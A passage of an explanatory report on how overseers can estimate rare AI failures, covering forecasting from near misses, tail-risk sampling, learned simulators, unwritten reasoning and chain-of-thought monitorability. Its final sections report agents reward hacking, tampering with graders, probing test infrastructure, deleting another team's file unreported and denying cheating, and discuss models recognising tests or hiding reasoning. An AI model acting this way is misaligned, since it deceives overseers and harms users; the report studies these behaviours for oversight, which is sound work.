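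The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the number of uses by the failure rate to get expected failures, using three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, while the broadest also counts gibberish and answers to requests the model should have refused. The choice can greatly change how models compare, since one model produced gibberish 6.1 percent of the time and another almost never did.

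### Tests that resemble deployment

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that testers notice every failure and that the system doesn't change after the test. Carrying the same box along the same route 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000 independent ones. Most importantly, the rule assumes that the tests resemble deployment. If the robot drops no boxes in a dry warehouse, that puts no bound on how often it will drop them on a wet floor.

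Published results often don't fit the 3/n rule. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from AI developers and finds that they count different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. Applying 3/n to both would give bounds that mean different things. A reported "0 percent" may also be rounded, or come without the number of trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, argue that evaluations readily show that a model can do something, but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it can't do it at rates that matter for policy.

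To make tests more realistic, OpenAI replays earlier ChatGPT conversations with a new model before release to see how it would have answered. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often models misbehave and revealed new kinds of misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The sample excluded conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so the estimates apply best to the remaining traffic.

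Even if 1.3 million conversations showed no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 2,300 per billion conversations. Replaying past conversations is also less useful for a model that people will use in new ways.

### Two robots with the same failure rate

Now suppose a company releases two robots that each drop 0.1 percent of boxes. The first learned by practising. It dropped 20 percent of the boxes in 1,000 practice trials, so its overseers have about 200 cases to study. The second had good priors and failed at 0.1 percent throughout. Its overseers would expect one case from the same number of trials, and the chance that they have none is

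0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37 percent.

The 200 cases don't directly measure the first robot's present failure rate, because the robot has changed since then. To estimate that rate, its overseers have to test the finished version, as they would with the second robot. The cases are useful mainly as examples of how the robot fails, and their usefulness depends on whether its late failures resemble its early ones.

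Suppose all the first robot's remaining failures involve boxes that are heavier at one end. If the robot failed with these boxes in 2 percent of the practice trials, about 20 of the 200 recorded failures show the problem. But suppose the remaining failures involve transparent boxes, which the robot dropped in 0.1 percent of trials from the beginning. Then there is a 37 percent chance that this robot's practice record, too, contains no example. If it does contain one, the other 200 or so failures involve problems the robot has already overcome.

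A long record of errors is therefore most useful when a problem is common early on and then becomes rare without disappearing.

Recorded failures can also help testers estimate how many kinds of failure they have yet to see. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a solution to a similar problem, estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. In its simplest form, for failures, the Good–Turing estimate is

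chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of trials.

If 1,000 trials of a finished system produce ten kinds of failure that each occur only once, the next trial has about a 1 percent chance of producing a new kind of failure. This estimate doesn't apply to the first robot's practice record, because the robot was changing while it practiced.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea for testers who want to check their results as they go and stop when the risk is low enough. Checking repeatedly normally makes a statistical guarantee unreliable, because a tester could stop at a lucky moment. The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a chosen level. The bets win money when a trial reveals nothing new and lose it when a trial reveals a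 new kind of failure. Testers can stop once the winnings are too large to be plausibly due to luck.

The researchers tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, of which at most a fifth contained a failure. An AI judge described the failures, which the researchers grouped into 538 kinds. In simulations that drew sessions at random from this set, testers needed an average of 3,045 sessions to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a new kind of failure. With a cheap automatic judge and occasional human-quality checks, they needed only 896 fully checked labels but 8,943 sessions.

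The second robot fails in only 0.1 percent of trials, so the chance that its next trial reveals a new kind of failure can't be higher than that. Good priors make new kinds of failure less frequent per use, though they also leave overseers with fewer examples of failure. But after ten million uses, this robot will have failed about 10,000 times, possibly in ways that nobody saw in testing.

### How much a failure or a clean record proves

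Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test result should change an overseer's mind. Suppose the overseer is deciding between two possible failure rates, p and half of p. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

If p is 1 percent, 520 clean trials divide the odds of the higher rate by about 14, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. If p is 0.1 percent, they multiply the odds by 0.77, so the overseer should hardly change their mind. A single failure in the 520 trials would instead multiply the odds by 1.54. For still rarer failures, the clean record provides almost no evidence, while one failure nearly doubles the odds.

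When failures are common, even seeing one can be evidence for the lower failure rate. If the higher rate, p, is 1 percent, one failure in 520 trials favors the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about five. Visible failures are therefore hardest to replace when they are rare, which is also when overseers are least likely to have seen any.

More discriminating tests can help. Kaur gives the example of a test that an unsafe model fails 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent. Passing it once is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials of an ordinary test when p is 0.1 percent. This supports using deliberately hard tasks, but a test that safe and unsafe models fail equally often provides no evidence, however many failures it produces. Testers need some idea of how the two kinds of model differ to design a good test.

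### Forecasting failures from near misses

Tests without failures can still contain near misses, such as cups left close to an edge, and testers can measure how close each one came to failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to forecast failures that a small test would probably miss. Its measure of a near miss is the probability that a question, or query, gets a model to give a particular harmful answer. A model may refuse a request almost every time and still have a one-in-a-million chance of complying. Researchers can often calculate the chance of a specific answer from the model's internal probabilities, without waiting for the model to give it.

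The riskiest query in a large set will usually be riskier than the riskiest one in a small set, simply because there are more chances to find a bad one. Jones and colleagues found that this increase often follows a regular pattern. In an invented example, the exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query | Exponent |
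|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 (10⁻²) | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) | 1 |

A tester with 1,000 queries would know only the first two rows and would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer. From the pattern in those rows, the tester could still predict that, among 100,000 queries, one might produce a harmful answer one time in ten.

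The actual method has four steps:

1. For each test query, calculate the probability p of the harmful answer and convert it to a risk score, s = −ln(−ln p). A higher score means a higher risk.
2. Rank the queries by score. In a test of 1,000, about one query in a thousand should score as high as the top one, about one in 500 as high as the second, and so on.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
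4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n should exceed, s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a, and convert it back into a probability.

Together these steps imply that

−ln p(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

where p(n) is the forecast probability for the riskiest of n queries, k is −1/a and C is a constant. In the table, k is about 0.3, since 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score falls in a nearly straight line as that score rises. This assumption about the model's riskiest queries may be wrong for some behaviours.

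To test the forecasts, the researchers generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological subjects. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the riskiest queries in much larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the results for 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sample sizes and models in their main comparison, 72 percent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that used the whole distribution of scores.

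A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in a thousand could mean anything from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred. But a test of 900 queries with no failures would have given no forecast at all for the riskiest query.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same harmful information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. They looked at cases where no test query produced the keyword more than half the time, but a query in the larger set did. In 75 percent of those cases, the forecasts correctly predicted that the larger set would contain such a query.

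The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers would break this assumption.

### Measuring the risk of one query

To use the method for harmful answers in general, testers need to measure very small probabilities for each query. Sampling many answers to each query takes a lot of computation, but it reveals failures that a single answer can miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

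They reduced the cost with importance sampling. They first altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. The estimate is the average, over the altered model's answers, of

h × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model),

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose harmful answers are 5,000 times as likely under the altered model, and 50 of its 100 answers are harmful. Each one then counts as only 1/5,000 of a failure, so the estimated risk for the original model is 50/5,000 divided by 100, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to produce a single example.

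In experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It lets overseers see failures again, but in a model they have deliberately made unsafe. If the altered model doesn't fail in the same ways as the original, the estimate may miss some of the risk. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and a judge that can recognise harmful answers. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that did not reason before answering.

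Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance that Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19 percent with the worst rewording. Testers who measured only the original request, however precisely, would have badly underestimated the risk.

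The researchers then used estimates for 30 percent of the reworded requests to predict the worst risks among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were close. However, the split was random, so versions of the same request appeared in both groups. Predicting across such a split is much easier than predicting how a model will respond to untested topics.

### Training a model to fail predictably

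Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined how the straight-line forecast fails. They used real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. With 44 test prompts, the actual worst probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast at each model's worst deployment size. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

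Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three main parts:

- **Chance.** The top scores in a small test vary from sample to sample. With the usual method, this tends to make forecasts slightly too high.
- **Curvature.** If risk rises faster than a straight line among the rarest queries, the forecast will be too low. If it levels off, the forecast will be too high.
- **Missing kinds of input.** A kind of prompt that makes up 0.3 percent of the total has about an 88 percent chance of being absent from 44 test prompts, but only about a 7 percent chance of being absent from 891. If that kind is unusually risky, a line based on the other prompts will be too low.

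On the toxic prompts, the riskiest deployment scores lay above the line. Upward curvature or a kind of prompt missing from the test would each produce this pattern, and the eleven-model comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The small test sets probably also made the forecasts less accurate, since Jones and colleagues used at least 100 queries and usually more. In another analysis of flagged and toxic prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the worst score in a set ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000, so a larger test does not guarantee a better forecast.

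They solve this by changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. Training it to be more predictable, without any safeguard, cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest chance of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would directly raise an input's risk score.

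With this safeguard, the squared error in the password game fell about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for ordinary safety training. The highest chance of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. In a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into traps, the squared error fell 14-fold, about the same as the 15-fold reduction from ordinary training to get better results.

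The first attempts with the WildChat prompts failed. The forecasts improved, but the models' replies broke down, mostly into strings of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as evidence for their method. A gentler version reduced the squared error 3.2-fold, and the model still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The typical error, measured in orders of magnitude, shrank by a factor of about 1.8, which is useful but much smaller than the improvement in the password game.

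A model might also learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer. The score in the password game measured only the first piece of text in a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later. The researchers checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version leaked it in none. Overseers would need similar checks for any behaviour they trained a model to make predictable. The method needs large sets of scored inputs for training. The researchers tested it only on new examples of the same kinds, with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

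### What forecasts can replace

When overseers can define a failure in advance, these methods can provide much of the information about its rate that visible errors would have given. They may do better, since early errors can be a poor guide to a finished system's failure rate. The second robot's overseers could measure how close each cup came to tipping and use those measurements to forecast the worst placement in a million. Physical skills seem to suit this approach well because distance, weight and force are easy to measure, but the forecasting studies used language models and a simulated grid, not physical robots.

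Forecasts are a much weaker substitute for errors that reveal a problem nobody had thought of. Testers have to decide what counts as a failure before they can calculate a risk score. If they had scored the CoinRun agent on how close it came to falling into gaps, they would have had no warning that it would ignore the coin. Replaying real conversations can reveal unexpected behaviour, and Li and colleagues' method can limit the chance of meeting a new kind of failure, but both depend on someone noticing failures when they occur.

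Even with forecasts, tests still need to resemble deployment. If the tests omit a risky kind of input, they may produce no failures or near misses to learn from, and a model that recognises tests could make both misleading. Overseers therefore have reason to test a system with good priors on a wider range of inputs than they would need for a system whose mistakes had already appeared in testing.

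## Reasoning and practice that overseers cannot see

A robot that rarely drops a box in testing may still have made many errors while learning that skill. Some would have been prediction errors in pretraining. Others could have happened in a simulated world, where dropping a box does no damage, or in unwritten reasoning just before the robot moved. Overseers may be able to recover part of this trial and error, but how much depends on where the errors happened, because developers can keep much better records of some than of others.

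### Errors during pretraining

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of 252,000 steps with 3,072 clips or images in each, or about 774 million attempts to fill in a missing part of a scene. The training program already calculates the error, so a developer can log it with little extra work. But the log would not show which high errors came from misjudging how an object falls.

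Developers examine far less than they could log. Meta's researchers checked the network's scores on other tasks every 60,000 steps, or about once per 184 million clips. They used three tests of recognising objects and actions to decide when to end the main phase. Checks like these can reveal problems. In one comparison, two versions of the network improved at about the same rate for most of the run, and then the one trained on less carefully selected video stopped improving. But a test of recognising actions would not show whether the network had ever expected an overhanging box to stay up.

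A developer who saves copies of the network during training can later show the box to each copy and see when the mistake disappears, whereas researchers who study infants can't go back to a child's fifth month. These tests would reveal gaps in the network's knowledge but little about what it might try to do, because at this stage it only predicts.

### Choosing a movement by predicting its result

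V-JEPA 2 can also control a robot arm. Assran and colleagues froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of an arm that people operated remotely. The predictor uses the arm's position, a proposed movement and the encoder's description of the current camera image to predict the description of the next image. The recordings included both failed and successful attempts, with no labels to distinguish them.

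To pick up a cup, the system needs an image of the goal, such as the gripper holding the cup. It then works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into lists of numbers.
2. The planning program draws 800 possible movements at random.
3. The predictor estimates the description that would follow each movement.
4. The program measures how far each prediction is from the goal, distance(a) = ‖P(a) − G‖₁, where P(a) is the predicted description after movement a and G is the description of the goal image.
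5. The program keeps the ten movements with the smallest distances and draws 800 new ones around them. It does ten rounds in all.
6. The arm makes the movement on which the search has settled, the camera takes a new image, and the process starts again.

The system compares 8,000 predicted outcomes before each movement, which takes about 16 seconds. Moving an object from one place to another takes 18 of these movements. Someone watching the arm would see the 18 movements but not the 144,000 predicted outcomes that the system compared.

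Most of the rejected movements would not help an overseer, because the program draws them at random and a bad one is not evidence of what the system tends to do. The gap between the predicted result of the chosen movement and the next camera image is more useful. A developer can log this gap after every movement, and a large one may mean that the robot has met something its model predicts poorly, even if it hasn't dropped anything. As with V-JEPA's surprise results, a change in appearance alone could also produce a large gap.

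A complete record would be enormous, since each description contains about 360,000 numbers. But a developer could save just the images, the arm's positions and the proposed movements (seven numbers each), and recalculate the predictions when needed. Assran and colleagues also trained a separate network to turn descriptions back into images. The decoded images showed that the model predicted a cup would move with a closed gripper and stay where it was if the gripper was open. They also showed a small error, with the predicted cup slightly lower than the real one. However, the images are blurry, and the network that produces them was trained only on descriptions of real frames, so it may decode predicted ones less reliably.

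Even with all this rehearsal, the robot still failed visibly, so its overseers would have plenty of failures to study. In two laboratories absent from the training data, the arm moved a cup to a new place in 16 of 20 trials but grasped a box in only 5 of 20. The researchers also had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well, because how the model inferred direction depended on the camera's angle.

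### Practice inside a learned simulator

V-JEPA 2's planning program discards its predictions once the arm has moved. Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, learns from them. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The training had three phases:

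1. **Building the simulator.** A network learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. **Imitation.** The network learned to predict what players did in each task and when they earned a reward.
3. **Practice.** Starting from a recorded moment, the agent chose an action, the simulator predicted the next frame, and the agent chose again.

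In the practice phase, the network also estimated how well each sequence was going. For each action, the training program calculated

A = R − v,

where R is the estimated reward from that point on and v is the reward the network had expected. If A was positive, the program made the action more likely in similar situations, and if it was negative, less likely.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training, so its failures in the practice phase happened only in the simulator's predictions. An earlier version trained in the game itself, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every agent trained that way found diamonds within 100 million steps. People could have recorded that version's failures as it played.

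A developer can still log the imagined sequences. Hafner and colleagues converted some of them into video, so a person can watch a failed attempt much as if it had happened in the game. Simulated practice may be easier to study than real practice, because a developer can return to the moment before a failure, change one thing and run the simulation again. But someone has to save the sequences and choose which ones to watch.

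The log can't include failures that the simulator doesn't reproduce. If a robot practised in a simulator where glass never broke, the log would show no breakages, however many glasses the robot dropped. When people played inside Dreamer 4's simulator, they completed 14 of 16 tasks, but the simulator used only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

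In 1,000 one-hour games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Its overseers would therefore see about 993 failures to find a diamond in the real game. Simulated practice would leave them with too few failures to observe only if the skill carried over to the real game much better than it did here.

### Simulators as a tool for overseers

Overseers can use learned simulators too. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo to predict what a robot's cameras would show as it moved. By adding hazards to the starting image, the team found potentially unsafe behaviour without putting anyone at risk, then reproduced examples on real robots. Compared with more than 1,600 real trials, the simulator ranked eight versions of the robot's control system accurately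 but underestimated their success rates. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon and Ye (2026) report a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores.

A simulator can rank robots correctly and still predict the wrong kinds of failure. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that dropped a cloth it was collecting, while its simulated counterpart tried to grasp the basket. A simple score would count this as agreement, since both failed. The benchmark tested seven learned simulators, partly against a conventional physics simulator. On the tasks that used the physics simulator, their average error in the frequency of planning and execution failures was between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points. The benchmark also included small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, chosen because they sharply lowered a robot's success rate. The learned simulators understated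 the drop in 95.2 percent of these comparisons. Understating it is more dangerous for an overseer than overstating it, because it makes a fragile robot look dependable.

Auditing a robot in a simulator is less reliable if the robot also trained in that simulator. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that one learned model can host both the training and the audit. If glass never breaks during training, it won't break during the audit either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator may misrank a system that exploits its errors. Training in a simulator can reward a system for exploiting those errors. Overseers would do better to test in a different simulator and keep some real-world trials.

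### What a model can answer without writing anything

Unwritten reasoning is harder to record in a useful form. A developer can log every wrong answer a language model gives, but a wrong idea that the model drops without writing it down leaves a trace only in the network's internal numbers.

*Think Fast: Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff, June 2026) estimates how much models can do without reasoning in text before they answer. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, in areas including mathematics, coding and tool use. The researchers used instructions and output limits to stop the models from writing out their reasoning.

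To measure difficulty, they used the time a person needs to answer each question with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the human time, b sets how quickly success falls as questions get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the model is right half the time. For GPT-5.5, h is about three minutes. Since 2019 the horizon has doubled about every 373 days, though the 95 percent interval runs from 167 to 691 days.

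The human times are uncertain because the researchers had measured times for only some benchmarks and relied on estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for others. When they kept only questions with measured times, the doubling rate stayed roughly the same. They also replaced human time with the smallest number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model o3-mini needed to reach the right answer in eight attempts. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the horizon had doubled every 437 days.

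Memory is a more serious complication, because a person may need three minutes to work out something that a model remembers, and some of the benchmarks include factual recall. Ward and colleagues included many questions that require reasoning, and they consider the result a good but imperfect measure of reasoning. Other features of the tests could make the estimated horizon too low. Models trained to reason in text may do unusually badly when they can't, and a model might learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent.

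The tests measure how much reasoning models could do unseen, which may be more than they actually do. Ward and colleagues do not claim that current models hide their reasoning, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. They think three minutes' worth of unseen reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan a long campaign for power. If the trend continues, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030.

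People make intuitive physical judgements in much less than three minutes. An adult can tell at a glance whether an overhanging box will fall. The benchmarks did not test physical judgement, but a model that judged boxes as well as an adult could probably do so without writing anything first.

### How much computation fits between readable steps

Most language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed series of layers to produce each token. A result from a late layer can reach the early layers again only through a token the model has written, so a long calculation in which each step depends on the last must pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) quantifies this argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations between one readable step and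 the next. Operations that can run at the same time count as one.

Their small example is a network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first middle layer, each unit multiplies the input by a number and applies a simple function, for a depth of 2.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers (1), adds them in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
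- The output unit multiplies four numbers (1) and adds them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

The network's total depth is 9, although it does 24 multiplications. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the depth is at most 4,490 with one billion parameters and 11,662 with 27 billion, so a model 27 times as large is only about 2.6 times as deep. Text length has little effect on depth, since doubling the length adds only 8 steps for the smallest model.

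Design changes can matter much more. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the size of the network's internal lists of numbers, T is the length of the text and K is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer with readable text | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes internal results from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
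| Reasoning steps in unreadable numbers instead of words | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit set by L, T or D |

*Adapted from Brown-Cohen and colleagues.*

A transformer that took 1,000 reasoning steps in numbers that people cannot read could have about 1,000 times the depth of one that wrote each step down.

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. For example, DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and revises them repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can read the intermediate drafts. If they can't, the depth grows roughly with the number of revisions, which is usually 12 to 16 and at most 48.

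In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding whether a step counts as readable. It does if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have neither added new kinds of output nor modified the model to treat the output as another type of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model. But text still counts as readable even if later training makes it unintelligible, so a low opaque serial depth does not guarantee that overseers can understand what a model writes.

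On this definition, Redwood Research found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought deeper than 17,000. GPT-6 Astra's depth is less certain. Redwood noted in September 2026 that Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and suspected that greater depth might be part of the reason. Sheffield and colleagues have since quoted OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That would rule out long chains of unreadable reasoning, though Redwood considers even a doubling equivalent to years of ordinary growth. The hidden reasoning state that Astra kept during the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't show whether its reasoning is unreadable, because a company may be able to read text that it withholds from outside testers.

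### Have recent gains come from written reasoning?

A good reply to these worries is that models have improved mainly by writing down more of their reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study of software tasks, in which models could reason in text and the time horizon doubled every 182 days. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the later gains to written reasoning. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* supports this with OpenAI's o1, which did far better than GPT-4o on mathematics and science questions. The improvement came from training o1 to reason in its chain of thought, which took little additional training computation.

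The gap may have widened since. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was growing about tenfold a year by 2026. The horizon without written reasoning only doubles each year. The tasks differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that models increasingly depend on written reasoning for the hardest things they do.

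This is reassuring about long plans, provided that developers keep using designs with low opaque depth and the text remains intelligible. It is less reassuring about anything a model can do quickly, because the unwritten horizon is still growing, though more slowly. Physical and causal priors mostly help with quick judgements. A household robot that can tell at once where a cup will be stable has no reasoning to write out, and its overseers may see only that it put the cup down safely. They could still require it to record where it expects the cup to come to rest, then compare that prediction with the result.

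## Failures found in testing and after release

Some of the leading models of 2026 have nearly clean records on some tests, but leading models still fail in ways that overseers can study. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5, a highly capable model, attacked a real software project during a test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later misbehaved more often than its less capable predecessors in simulations of similar tests. These records mostly concern cheating and unauthorised actions by software agents, so they bear on whether greater capability leaves overseers with few failures to study, but they don't isolate the role of physical or causal priors. Failures by driverless cars are more relevant to physical priors.

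### How often agents cheat

An agent cheats, or "reward hacks", when it passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often 20 models do this across 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

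| Model | Runs with cheating (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

*Selected results from Gray Swan's tests, as reported by Gray Swan and Faisal.*

Newer models from the same company tend to cheat less. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper line. Capability is less useful for predicting cheating across companies. Grok 4.7 cheated in about half its runs, yet *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) ranked its predecessor, Grok 4.6, second of 20 models at predicting how software responds to an action.

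The order at the top of the table is uncertain. Gray Swan repeated each version of a scenario only five times, and the interval around Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The score is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 percent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. An overseer could keep the first model away from the kind of task it cheats on, but this would not work for the second model because it cheats on every kind.

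A low score also has several possible explanations, and Gray Swan's percentages are consistent with all of them. The model may have solved the tasks honestly and had no reason to cheat, or training may have taught it not to cheat even when it is stuck. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, or cheated in a way that the graders missed.

Harder tasks can help separate the first two explanations. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that grades their work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only while a model can still solve the task honestly. This is some evidence for the most worrying case in the argument about priors, an agent that cheats only after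 its honest attempts fail. It also shows that testers can elicit this behaviour before release by making tasks hard enough.

How often a model cheats also depends on the loopholes available to it. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes that closed loopholes cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, without lowering success on the tasks. Those two figures imply a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Two models with very different tendencies to cheat could therefore have similar cheating rates if one took a test with fewer loopholes.

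The result also depends on how closely someone checks the logs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, not only those of passes. As a share of all attempts, cheated passes in the newer audit come to about 15 percent, some 50 times NIST's figure. Differences in the models and their internet access may explain part of that gap.

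The strictest instructions not to cheat lowered the models' cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British government test cheated and that most would not admit it, so asking models afterwards whether they cheated is no substitute for an audit.

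Most of these tests give one agent one task. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, many of which could see their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the shared record listed the cheat as accepted, 94 percent of them cheated, and 34 percent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70 percent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those that had seen none. An overseer who knows only how an agent behaves alone could badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team.

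### A test that exposed a different failure

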